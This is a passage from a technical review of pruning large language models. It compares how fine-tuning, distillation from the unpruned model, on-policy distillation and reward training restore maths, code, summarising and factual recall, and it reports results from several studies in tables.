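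FActScore measures precision, the share of a model's claims that are true, but not recall, the share of important facts the model includes. This is a serious gap when judging pruned models. If the original model writes 40 facts about a person and 24 are supported, it scores 60%. If its pruned copy writes only ten and eight are supported, it scores 80%, although the reader gets 16 fewer true facts. In the human comparison by Chrysostomou and colleagues, summaries from models with half their weights set to zero left out more and invented less. A repetition loop could also distort the score, because each copy of a true sentence would count as further supported facts unless the scorer removes duplicates.

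Later methods add coverage, which requires deciding what a good answer should contain. LongFact, a benchmark from 2024, divides the number of supported claims by a target, the median number of claims that a group of models wrote. The target therefore depends on which models are in the group. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build a list of reference facts from retrieved documents instead. A language model extracts the facts, the program merges near-duplicates, and a judge model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for its importance to the topic. A weighted sum of the two ratings gives the fact a weight $w_k$, and the weighted recall is

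$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the answer covers fact } k]}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

If three reference facts have weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.25 and the answer covers the first and third, plain recall is 67% and weighted recall is 1.25/2, or 62.5%. The method also calculates precision and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low.

Jafari and colleagues tested unpruned models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which pruning researchers often use as a starting point:

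| Model | Biographies: precision / recall | LongFact prompts: precision / recall | LongForm prompts: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% / 5.0% | 35.9% / 30.3% | 22.7% / 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 14.0% / 9.9% | 34.4% / 31.8% | 27.7% / 8.5% |

These scores are much lower than those reported by Min and colleagues, probably in part because a true claim counts as unsupported if the few retrieved passages don't mention it. Each biography had 11.4 reference facts on average, so a recall of 5% means the 8-billion-parameter model covered about half a fact per person. A pruned version could hardly do worse, so these biographies can't show much of the damage from pruning. The LongFact prompts, which cover 38 topics, leave more room for scores to fall.

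Most pruning researchers, including Lee and colleagues, Song and Zheng, and Shrestha and colleagues, have not scored atomic facts in their pruned models' outputs. Lee and colleagues tested truthfulness only with the MC2 version of TruthfulQA, which supplies the candidate answers and whose score can rise as a model gets worse.

The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who had GPT-5.5 mark open-ended answers. After their retraining, which greatly reduced looping, Qwen3-4B with nine layers removed scored 7.9 for summaries, against 8.9 for the original model, but 2.0 for question answering, against 4.4. Measured from the minimum mark of 1, it kept 88% of the original's score for summarising a supplied text and 31% for answering questions, very probably from memory. A pruned model can therefore write readable text and still be a poor source of facts. However, GPT-5.5 gave each answer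 a single overall mark, so the scores don't distinguish false statements from omissions or clumsy writing.

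## What fine-tuning on a small budget restores

Almost everyone who prunes a model trains it further before using it, usually on a small budget. *TriSP* is typical in training rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices only, with two passes over 25,000 examples from Alpaca. Shrestha and colleagues used 50,000 to 90,000 examples and one 80-gigabyte graphics card. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) ran much of the training for *What Breaks and What Comes Back* on 8-gigabyte laptop graphics cards, using one million tokens per run. Mistral AI, by comparison, retrained its pruned Ministral models on one to three trillion tokens.

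### What a small budget can repair

Suppose a developer deletes layers 21 to 28 of a 32-layer model. Layer 29 now receives the output of layer 20, although its matrices were trained on the output of layer 28. The two vectors are usually similar, because developers tend to delete layers that change the vector little, and a small adjustment to the remaining matrices can correct for much of the difference. In an extreme case, Liu and Liu recovered most of a model's TriviaQA score by rescaling with just eight numbers. Brief training can also restore the form of an answer, such as when to stop or how to lay out a solution. A few thousand examples may be enough for that, because they all teach the same habits.

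Learning one fact teaches a model almost nothing about the next, so fine-tuning has to reteach lost facts one by one. If 50,000 training answers contain four facts each, they cover at most 200,000 facts, and two passes over the data show each fact twice. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about a thousand exposures per biography to reach full storage capacity. If brief fine-tuning improves a pruned model's accuracy on questions whose answers were not in the training data, the model must still have stored most of the answers it newly gets right.

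### Healing after layer deletion

Gromov and colleagues called this kind of repair "healing". After deleting a block of layers, they trained QLoRA adapters on the remaining feed-forward matrices for 5,000 steps, using web pages from the C4 dataset. Models of up to 7 billion weights saw 164 million tokens, and larger ones saw 328 million. Each run fitted on one 40-gigabyte GPU. For Llama-2-7B, the adapters had rank 2, which gave about 91,000 trainable weights per layer, compared with about 202 million weights in each deleted layer. At Allen-Zhu and Li's upper limit of two bits per weight, adapters on all 32 layers could store about 6 million bits, while a single deleted layer could store up to 400 million.

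Healing made little difference to MMLU but had a large effect on next-token loss. Without healing, the loss rose to the level of random guessing at about the same amount of pruning that made MMLU collapse, but with healing it rose slowly and steadily. In Llama-2-70B, the loss did not jump even with 80% of the layers removed, far beyond the point where MMLU had fallen to chance. Healing also helped more on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, than on MMLU, which fits the pattern that reading comprehension survives pruning better than knowledge does.

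Models whose deepest layers were simply deleted did badly on every test until they were healed by fine-tuning. Gromov and colleagues take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the connection between the remaining layers and doesn't add knowledge. The argument is indirect, because two damaged models could also reach similar scores by learning the same things from the same text. The MMLU result is better evidence, since fine-tuning restored the ability to predict web text but left MMLU scores at chance.

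Some of the apparent recovery from fine-tuning can be ordinary adaptation to the training text. *No Free Swap* (2026) controls for this by training adapters on the unpruned Qwen3-8B, which lowered its perplexity on WikiText-2 from 23.5 to 17.3. With that gain subtracted, the same training reversed 60% of the increase in perplexity from removing one layer and 48% of the increase from removing three.

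Heavier pruning seems to require more fine-tuning data to repair. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that, after lighter pruning, fine-tuning on 5% of the training data brought vision-language models to over 90% of the performance they reached with all of it. Models pruned by more than 50% needed the full dataset. The paper describes fine-tuning as calibrating the remaining weights in the lighter case and as relearning in the heavier one.

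### Training on the original model's own answers

Shrestha and colleagues tested how much a small amount of training can restore when the data are as suitable as possible. They took the prompts from Alpaca and Dolci, another instruction set, replaced the answers with ones written by the unpruned model, and trained the pruned model on the result with QLoRA. This is a simple form of distillation in which the student is trained on the teacher's text but not its probabilities. They kept wrong answers because the aim was to copy the original model's behaviour.

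With a quarter of its layers removed using Block Influence, Llama-3.1-8B kept 91.4% of its original score on seven multiple-choice tests after training on its own answers to the Alpaca prompts. With Dolci prompts, it kept 90.3% of its score on those tests and 63.4% of its average score on four tests that require writing. The table shows the Dolci results for all four models as percentages of the original scores. MMLU is one of the seven multiple-choice tests.

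| Model | Seven multiple-choice tests | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM | Average of the four writing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3% | 98.4% | 75.8% | 63.4% | 39.0% | 75.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5% | 54.5% | 32.9% | 28.3% | 39.8% | 86.1% | 46.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 85.9% | 90.4% | 25.9% | 38.9% | 29.8% | 87.6% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1% | 90.8% | 39.5% | 50.9% | 71.5% | 6.6% | 42.1% |

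As before, guessing inflates the multiple-choice averages. Qwen's MMLU accuracy was 40.4%, down from about 74% originally, so it kept only 31% of its margin above chance. With the last seven layers removed instead, and training with Alpaca prompts, Qwen reached 62.8% on MMLU but solved only 2.2% of the GSM8K problems. Training on tens of thousands of good answers did not make up for the loss of either set of layers.

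Fine-tuning on the original model's answers worked much better than fine-tuning on the answers supplied with the datasets, mostly on the writing tests. After training on Dolci's supplied answers, the pruned Llama kept 87.8% of the original's multiple-choice score and 32.2% of its writing score. Training on the original Llama's answers raised these to 90.3% and 63.4%. More than half of the writing gain came from XSUM, a test of one-sentence news summaries, where the score rose from 7% of the original's to 75%. Training on well-written answers is unlikely to have destroyed the model's ability to read a news story, so the 7% was probably due to the form of its summaries.

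The contrast was sharper with Alpaca. Llama scored 24.2% on MMLU after training on the supplied answers, no better than guessing, and 65.7% after training on its own answers, close to the original 68%. Alpaca's prompts are everyday instructions, so the new answers can't have taught the model MMLU's 57 subjects. If both models had lost the same layers, the knowledge needed to recognise the right options must have survived pruning. The comparison isn't exact, because the 24.2% comes from an earlier study by Lu and colleagues that used ordinary LoRA.

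### Training on the test's own subject

Shrestha and colleagues then tried conditions that should favour recovery on maths. The unpruned model wrote eight solutions to each of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems. The researchers then trained every weight of the pruned model on most of these solutions, for two epochs on three 80-gigabyte GPUs. They removed seven layers from Qwen and eight each from Llama and Mistral.

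| Model | GSM8K, original | After pruning | Best score after maths training | Share of training solutions that were right | After QLoRA on general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% | 86.0% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% | 94.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | – | 11.3% | 42.6% | about 18% |

None of the models came close to its original score, even though the table uses a slightly generous measure, the best test score at any point in training. Bad training solutions can't explain the shortfall for Llama and Qwen, but they may have lowered Mistral's score.

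The last column shows that Llama and Mistral did better at maths after the general QLoRA instruction training described above than after full training on maths. The maths-only scores therefore don't show the most that training on a small budget can recover. The two sets of runs may not have removed exactly the same layers, which could account for some of the difference.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to GSM8K problems recovered more of the lost accuracy. Starting from models already trained on their own answers, it raised Qwen from 33% to 42% of its original GSM8K score and Mistral from 40% to about 61%. Mistral's accuracy dropped sharply when training continued beyond 1,500 steps.

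### Smaller cuts and bigger budgets

Removing fewer layers preserved more writing ability but saved less time. These are the results for Llama, after the same training on its own answers:

| Layers removed, out of 32 | Average kept on the four writing tests | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80.0% | 1.13× |
| 6 | 69.8% | 1.23× |
| 8 | 63.4% | 1.30× |

Even the lightest of these cuts lowers the writing score by a fifth for a 13% gain in speed. Qwen lost ability faster, keeping 79.6% of it with two of its 28 layers removed, 56.6% with five and 46.8% with seven.

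A bigger training budget changed what Qwen recovered but hardly changed the average. Shrestha and colleagues compared three ways of training the model with seven layers removed:

| Training | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QLoRA, about 90,000 answers | 32.9% | 28.3% | 39.8% | 86.1% | 46.8% |
| Every weight, same answers | 46.4% | 30.0% | 39.1% | 78.1% | 48.4% |
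| QLoRA, one million answers | 53.6% | 40.8% | 26.1% | 71.5% | 48.0% |

According to the paper, neither QLoRA nor dataset size explains the gap. That holds for the average, but maths recovery rose from a third to over a half with ten times the data, so maths was still improving. Losses on MBPP+ and XSUM cancelled out that gain. It isn't clear whether those losses reflect the mix of training prompts or a limit on what the smaller model can do at once.

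Some basic skills barely recovered. In one test, Qwen had to supply the missing last bracket of 200 short Python expressions. It got 85% right before pruning, 40% after pruning and 49.5% after training on its own answers. Guessing among the three kinds of bracket would score about 33%. Training also recovered only part of the loss on the single-digit arithmetic test described earlier.

Shrestha and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the original Qwen and 100 from the pruned and retrained one. Logic errors made up 67 of the original model's sample and 66 of the retrained model's, while purely arithmetic errors rose from 14 to 23. But the original model gets about 140 of the 1,319 test problems wrong, and the retrained one about 930. Scaled to those totals, logic errors rose from roughly 95 to 615 and arithmetic errors from roughly 20 to 215. Shrestha and colleagues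 describe the number of logic errors as nearly unchanged, which is true only of their share. Formatting failures, in which the scoring program could not extract a correct answer, fell from 18 to 6 per 100 errors.

### Which data to train on

Salim and colleagues tested whether Alpaca instructions, GSM8K maths problems or a mixture of the two works best for recovery after removing attention heads and channels, using 1.5 million tokens from each source. They updated every weight through on-policy distillation, with Google's larger Gemma 3 12B as the teacher. Averaged over all their pruned models, instruction data raised the overall score by 1.0 percentage point, the mixture by 0.9 and maths data by 0.5. They conclude that instruction data recovers the most, even when the target task is maths.

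Their full results support that for instruction-following but not clearly for maths. The table covers models pruned with maths problems as the calibration text:

| Share removed | Recovery data | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU and ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | none | 50.6% | 54.6% | 39.9% |
| 30% | instructions | 50.9% | 58.0% | 39.8% |
| 30% | maths | 51.8% | 55.5% | 39.6% |
| 50% | none | 19.6% | 30.9% | 29.5% |
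| 50% | instructions | 17.7% | 40.3% | 28.8% |
| 50% | maths | 20.9% | 32.1% | 29.8% |

At the 50% cut, fine-tuning on instruction data raised IFEval by more than nine points and lowered GSM8K by two. Neither kind of data changed MMLU or ARC by more than a point. Salim and colleagues ran each fine-tuning once, so differences of a point or two on GSM8K could be due to chance.

The training was also very light. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was a twentieth of what Shrestha and colleagues used when they trained every weight. In a side experiment at the same learning rate, ordinary fine-tuning on 2.5 million tokens changed no reported score by more than 0.7 points. The small gains are therefore weak evidence about how much a pruned model can recover, or about which data would work best with stronger training.

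Salim and colleagues also tried to separate wrong answers from degenerate ones. They counted a response as degenerate if it compressed to less than 30% of its size, a sign of heavy repetition, or if one three-word sequence made up more than half of it. The original model gave degenerate responses to 0.3% of GSM8K problems. After a 50% cut with no recovery training, the average was 27%. One pruned model answered the question about Trent's age by adding a string of threes and a five to 30 and getting 9. Salim and colleagues see these figures as support for their view that much of the measured loss is in the form of the responses.

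The detector's figures give a rough limit on how much of the loss this explanation can account for. With maths calibration, the model cut by 50% solved 19.6% of the problems and gave degenerate responses to about 10%, so about 70% of its answers were coherent but wrong. With book calibration, 51% were degenerate and about 47% were coherent but wrong. Better form alone would therefore recover a small part of the loss with maths calibration and at most half with book calibration. The detector checks only for repetition, so it would not flag a fluent reply that ignored the question.

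A single solved example in the prompt can sometimes fix the form of a pruned model's answers without any training, as may have happened in Wen and colleagues' unstructured pruning experiment.

### Form comes back before skill, and knowledge hardly moves

Dhoka and colleagues come closest to testing whether increasing a small amount of fine-tuning restores knowledge. They removed between 12.5% and 25% of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. They then trained the pruned models on answers from the unpruned ones, divided equally among five skills and a general set. One skill was function calling, in which the model writes a request in a fixed format for a program to run. Each cell in the table gives the score as a share of the original after pruning, after one million tokens of training, and after 4.48 million.

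| Model | Function calling | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 54% → 62% | 0% → 21% → 29% | 57% → 67% → 67% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% → 93% → 77% | 6% → 15% → 34% | 87% → 96% → 94% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 4% → 97% → 98% | 2% → 21% → 37% | 72% → 81% → 80% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% → 88% → 90% | 7% → 38% → 58% | 76% → 115% → 115% |

Function calling recovered quickly. Before fine-tuning, the pruned Llama produced a parseable request for only 6% of the prompts, so much of the damage was to the format of its output. Maths recovered slowly and kept improving with more training tokens. MMLU scores rose at first and then stayed flat, even though training was more than four times as long.

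Qwen's results are the most informative about knowledge, because its MMLU accuracy was 58% before pruning. Pruning lowered it to about 33%, and both lengths of training raised it to about 39%, leaving 42% of its original margin above guessing. Llama started at 32% and OLMo at 36%, too close to the 25% expected from guessing for their MMLU results to be very informative. The test used 300 questions, so each figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points. The comparison also favours maths, because the maths examples came from GSM8K's own training problems, while only the general set, a sixth of the data, was meant to help with knowledge.

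The choice of which weights to train also matters. Fully training only the last three layers left every model except Llama 5 to 18 points worse, on average over the six skills, than putting adapters on every layer. Llama did about equally well with either method. The overall pattern fits the idea that much of the repair has to happen near where the model was pruned.

### Whether fine-tuning can teach the facts again

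None of these structured pruning studies ran a closed-book test both before and after a small amount of fine-tuning, which would directly measure how much factual recall the training restores. The closest results come from unstructured pruning, where Hoang and colleagues gained a few points on TriviaQA by training adapters on general text. Ding and colleagues tested structurally pruned models on closed-book questions, but only after retraining.

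Research on unpruned models explains why the gains should be small. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short closed-book questions. They first sorted the questions by how well the model already knew the answers. They tested each question with ten prompts containing different solved examples, and took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt. Under greedy decoding, the model answered 24% of the questions correctly with every prompt and 23% with only some prompts. It answered another 17% correctly only when sampling, and these cases resemble the outranked answers discussed earlier. It never answered the remaining 36% correctly.

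They then fine-tuned on some questions and tested on others, so that the training could not supply the test answers. The table shows greedy accuracy on each group of test questions. For the first two rows, training stopped at its best point, after five to ten epochs. For the last row, it continued for 50.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions | Always right before | Sometimes right | Right only when sampling | Never right |
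|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mixture, best point | 43.5% | 98.0% | 67.6% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Only never-right facts, best point | 37.5% | 95.6% | 52.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% |
| Only never-right facts, 50 epochs | 25.8% | 55.8% | 36.6% | 12.2% | 3.2% |

Fine-tuning on the natural mixture turned only about one in seven of the sampling-only answers into the model's top answer, and almost none of the unknown ones. If pruned models behave the same way, a small amount of fine-tuning should recover answers that fell just below the top, a small share of those that fell further, and almost none of those that were lost.

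Adding the lost facts to the training data might seem the obvious remedy, but the last row shows a cost. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones, and by the time it had learned them all, it had started getting questions wrong that it used to answer reliably. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the test accuracy, in per cent:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

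Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of already known facts that the model now answers correctly, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. With equal numbers of each, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned both halves should score about 36.4%. The effect also appeared on kinds of questions missing from the training data, so Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a habit of giving answers it has no basis for. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that, after learning new facts, a model gives the words in the answers a higher probability even in irrelevant contexts.

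Fine-tuning a pruned model on the original model's answers might encourage it to guess, because those answers may contain many facts that the pruned model has lost. One or two passes over the data are probably too few to do much harm, since the damage came late in training in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, but they are also too few to teach the model those facts.

Gekhman and colleagues avoided most of the harm by leaving out the unknown questions or replacing their answers with "I don't know". With the second method, the model answered 59% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was unchanged after the full 50 epochs. A developer could use the pruned model to sort training questions in the same way, which would require generating 170 answers per question.

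## What distillation from the unpruned model restores

Fine-tuning on the original model's answers trains the pruned model only on the tokens the original generated. Distillation can also use the probabilities the original assigned to the possible tokens at each position. Anyone who prunes a model still has the original, so getting these probabilities takes only the compute needed to run it.

### Whose text, and which signal

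Retraining methods differ in who writes the training text and in what the pruned model learns from it. Zhang and colleagues compared five combinations:

| Method | Text used for training | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | answers from a dataset | the single next token |
| Sequence-level distillation | answers written by the original model | the single next token |
| Standard distillation | answers from a dataset | the original model's probabilities at every token |
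| Reward training | the pruned model's own answers | one pass or fail for the whole answer |
| On-policy distillation | the pruned model's own answers | the original model's probabilities at every token |

The self-generated responses that Shrestha and colleagues used are an example of sequence-level distillation.

The problem about 32 chickens that each lay six eggs a day, where a pruned model calculated 32 × 6 as 364, shows how these methods differ. With fixed text, the pruned model trains on a correct solution, so it never trains on its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, it generates its own solution, which the original model then processes. After "32 × 6 =", the original puts most of its probability on 192, and training moves the pruned model towards that. The original also supplies probabilities for what should follow the wrong number. A reward would show only that the final answer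 was wrong, not where the error occurred.

On-policy distillation needs no correct answers and no checking program, so it also works for open-ended prompts.

### The loss, and why loops waste it

Let $y$ be an answer that the pruned model has sampled, $p_t$ the original model's probabilities for token $t$ given the text so far, and $q_t$ the pruned model's. Zhang and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D(p_t, q_t)\right], \qquad D(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i},$$

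where $m = (p+q)/2$ and the expectation is over prompts and sampled answers. $D$ is zero when the two models agree and can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the original gives two tokens 80% and 20% and the pruned model gives them 40% and 60%, $D$ is about 0.086. To save memory, they compare the original's 100 most probable tokens individually and combine the rest.

Standard distillation usually minimises $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, which heavily penalises the pruned model for giving almost no probability to a token that the original favours. A pruned model with too little capacity to match the original may spread its probability too widely as a result. Swapping $p$ and $q$ tends to make the model concentrate its probability on too few tokens. Zhang and colleagues chose $D$ as a compromise between the two.

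Repetition loops make much of this training useless. As the section on long outputs described, the original model would also continue a loop that is well under way, so the two models agree there. When they are close to agreement, the gradient on the pruned model's score for token $j$ is roughly $(q_j - p_j)/4$, which shrinks to zero. Zhang and colleagues measured an average divergence of 0.051 on ordinary tokens and 0.0014 inside long loops. Distillation therefore does little to help the pruned model leave a long loop, and can help only before the loop starts or in its first few repetitions.

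### How ShortOPD controls answer length

With the answer limit fixed at 2,048 tokens, between 55% and 75% of the pruned model's answers ended in loops early in training. ShortOPD, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, shortens the limit while this is happening and raises it again later:

1. The pruned model writes a batch of answers up to the current limit, which starts at 2,048 tokens.
2. A program finds the answers that end in a loop and those that reach the limit without looping. It also estimates each answer's usable length, meaning the number of tokens before any loop.
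3. The original model reads all the answers, and the pruned model trains on every token, including those inside loops.
4. The program averages these figures over recent steps. If more than 45% of answers loop, it sets a target 15% above the average usable length, provided that is below the current limit. If fewer than 20% loop and more than 10% reach the limit cleanly, the target is 25% above the current limit. Otherwise the limit stays the same.
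5. The limit moves 30% of the way to the target, always staying between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

Suppose the limit is 2,048, 60% of answers are looping and the average usable length is 800 tokens. The target is then 920, and the next limit is 0.7 × 2,048 + 0.3 × 920, or 1,712 after rounding to a multiple of 16. The program doesn't use the loss to set the limit because the loss is lowest when the model loops most.

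In the main experiment, the token limit fell to 1,024 and later returned to 2,048. Training took 8.5 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 11.1 hours at a fixed limit of 2,048 and 35.9 hours at 8,192. Average scores ranged from 48.5 to 50.2 out of 100, and ShortOPD's was the lowest. Length control therefore saves time but doesn't improve the result, so the gains described next come from on-policy distillation itself.

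### What returns after losing a quarter of the layers

Zhang and colleagues removed nine of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers, then retrained the pruned model with each method for 710 steps on the same mixture of maths, code and general prompts. They scored the first four tests as percentages and the other four from 1 to 10. To calculate the average, they multiplied the judge's marks by ten.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | General instructions | Question answering | Summarising | Conversation | Average |
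|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.1 | 89.4 | 75.0 | 80.5 | 6.64 | 4.38 | 8.86 | 6.95 | 75.2 |
| Pruned | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 5.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 25.9 | 9.4 | 26.8 | 29.2 | 1.91 | 1.19 | 3.12 | 1.59 | 21.2 |
| Sequence-level distillation | 32.8 | 12.2 | 29.9 | 41.3 | 2.52 | 1.38 | 5.26 | 2.10 | 28.6 |
| Standard distillation | 29.3 | 9.6 | 29.3 | 39.3 | 2.94 | 1.48 | 6.89 | 2.36 | 30.5 |
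| ShortOPD | 62.7 | 42.0 | 43.9 | 49.8 | 4.68 | 2.04 | 7.94 | 4.28 | 48.5 |
| ShortOPD, three times as long | 72.7 | 55.2 | 54.3 | 57.2 | 5.14 | 2.21 | 8.15 | 4.89 | 55.4 |

Using the original model's probabilities on fixed text improved the average by only two points over sequence-level distillation. Having the pruned model write the text added another 18 points. ShortOPD also had the best average for a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B and for Qwen3-8B with and without written reasoning.

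The rankings are almost reversed on multiple-choice tests. On average across four of these tests, the original model scored 76.7%, the pruned model 45.7%, plain fine-tuning 74.9%, standard distillation 74.4% and ShortOPD 67.6%. Based on these scores, plain fine-tuning would look like the best recovery method, but it solved only a quarter of the GSM8K problems. Running ShortOPD after plain fine-tuning raised the multiple-choice average to 76.8%, so the two methods can complement each other.

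Question answering, very probably a closed-book test, recovered least after distillation. The pruned model regained 31% of the original model's score above the minimum, compared with 88% for summarising. Longer training barely helped, raising the question-answering score from 2.04 to 2.20 with a second pass over the prompts and to 2.21 with a third. Over the same two extra passes, the MATH-500 score rose by 13 points and was still improving.

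Qwen3-8B without written reasoning scored 1.45 on question answering after ShortOPD, compared with 4.26 for the original model. Plain fine-tuning scored 1.51, and this was the only one of the eight tests on which it did better than ShortOPD. Zhang and colleagues used different sampling settings for the 8B and 4B models, so the two results are hard to compare, but neither model got near its original score.

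This pattern fits the earlier point that training has to reteach lost facts one by one, whereas a correction to the model's multiplication can carry over to many new problems. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the model learned the facts that came up in its training prompts, so this explanation is only an inference.

### Width pruning and recovery

Zhang and colleagues also retrained the width-pruned and hybrid copies of Qwen3-4B described earlier, which are about the same size as the depth-pruned one. Each cell shows the score after standard distillation, then after ShortOPD.

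| Test | Depth-pruned | Width-pruned | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29.3 → 62.7 | 47.8 → 69.8 | 55.2 → 73.9 |
| MATH-500 | 9.6 → 42.0 | 22.8 → 46.2 | 30.0 → 54.4 |
| HumanEval | 29.3 → 43.9 | 32.9 → 35.4 | 43.3 → 42.7 |
| MBPP | 39.3 → 49.8 | 45.1 → 49.0 | 47.9 → 56.8 |
| Question answering | 1.48 → 2.04 | 2.42 → 2.44 | 2.15 → 2.46 |
| Summarising | 6.89 → 7.94 | 8.20 → 8.31 | 8.00 → 8.21 |
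| Average of all eight tests | 30.5 → 48.5 | 43.7 → 51.5 | 46.2 → 55.2 |

Standard distillation works much better when the model keeps all or most of its layers, so on-policy training adds eight or nine points instead of 18. Most of that gain is in maths. On-policy training adds almost nothing to question answering in the width-pruned model.

The width-pruned model recovered 43% of the original's question-answering score above the minimum, compared with 31% for the depth-pruned model. In the study by Ding and colleagues, however, deleting layers harmed recall on PopQA less than width pruning did. That study used different models, pruning methods and retraining, so the two results don't settle which kind of pruning preserves factual recall better.

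### The training prompts decide what returns

On-policy distillation corrects the pruned model only in situations that the training prompts produce. To test how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues repeated the depth-pruning experiment without one of the three kinds of prompt, adding more of the other two to keep the amount of training the same.

| Prompts used | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | Question answering | Summarising | Average of all eight tests |
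|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 62.7 | 42.0 | 43.9 | 49.8 | 2.04 | 7.94 | 48.5 |
| No maths | 8.0 | 6.0 | 28.7 | 43.2 | 1.73 | 7.19 | 30.5 |
| No code | 58.5 | 33.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.15 | 7.88 | 35.0 |
| No general prompts | 54.2 | 28.8 | 48.2 | 50.2 | 1.51 | 5.41 | 39.0 |

Without maths prompts, the model recovered almost none of its maths ability, and without code prompts it solved only one of 164 HumanEval problems. General prompts also helped maths somewhat, since leaving them out lowered both maths scores. Salim and colleagues concluded that instruction data was best even for maths, but they trained so lightly that the choice of data hardly changed their maths scores, whereas here it determined whether maths ability returned at all.

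*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that the data mixture mattered less when retraining a much larger reasoning model. After about six billion tokens of distillation, average accuracy was 57.5% when reasoning tasks made up half the data, 58.5% when they made up 70%, and 57.2% when they made up 90%. All three mixtures contained plenty of reasoning data, though, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the data leaves out a whole skill.

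### Why rewards alone failed

Reward training also uses the pruned model's own answers. Zhang and colleagues tried two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on 29,585 maths and code prompts. The model received a reward if its maths answer was right or its program passed a hidden test. PPO uses a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, while GRPO compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same prompt.

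Before training, the pruned Qwen3-4B solved 1.1% of GSM8K problems and scored zero on code. Training gave it eight tries at each prompt. If each try had a 1.1% chance of success, all eight would fail on about 91% of the maths prompts. GRPO learns by comparing the answers to a prompt, so it learns nothing when all eight are equally bad.

| Method, Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
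| Pruned, no training | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| ShortOPD, same prompts | 58.7% | 38.0% | 41.5% | 44.4% |

With Qwen3-8B, PPO reached 14.8% on GSM8K but still solved no code problems. Shrestha and colleagues did get further gains from rewards, but only after fine-tuning the pruned model on the unpruned model's answers, by which time it solved many more problems. A model that lost only four layers, and so solves about half of GSM8K in a single try, might also learn from rewards directly, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

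### Objectives aimed at loops

Lee and colleagues designed two additions to fine-tuning that specifically target loops. They tested both on Llama models with 25% of their width pruned, fine-tuned with low-rank adapters on the Alpaca data.

FOCUS changes the weight of each token $v$ in the distillation loss according to the original model's probability for it, $q(v)$. (Here $q$ is the original and $p$ the pruned model, the reverse of the notation above.)

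$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FOCUS}} = \sum_v w(v)\,q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}, \qquad w(v) = q(v)^{\beta} + (1-q(v))^{\gamma}.$$

Lee and colleagues show that this is equivalent to standard distillation from the original model with its probabilities changed to be proportional to $w(v)q(v)$. For example, with both exponents set to 2, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 55%, 31% and 14%. This slightly flatter target gives the pruned model more ways out of a repetitive loop.

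They describe FOCUS mainly as a way to keep the pruned model from giving probability to tokens that are almost impossible under the original model. The formula makes that explanation doubtful, since such a token's term is still multiplied by a probability close to zero. The flatter target explains their measurements better. FOCUS increased the number of tokens within the pruned model's top 90% of probability from 148.6 to 202.1. When they fed the model a sentence repeated up to ten times, its probability of continuing the repetition also rose more slowly than after standard distillation.

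RePAIR uses pairs of texts. The pruned model writes continuations, and a program keeps those that loop and cuts them just before the first repetition. The original model then writes a better continuation from the same point. If $\ell^-$ is the pruned model's average loss per token on the looping version and $\ell^+$ its loss on the better one, training minimises

$$\max(0,\; m + \ell^+ - \ell^-).$$

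This is zero once the pruned model's loss on the looping text exceeds its loss on the better text by the margin $m$. About 4,000 pairs worked almost as well as the full 12,000.

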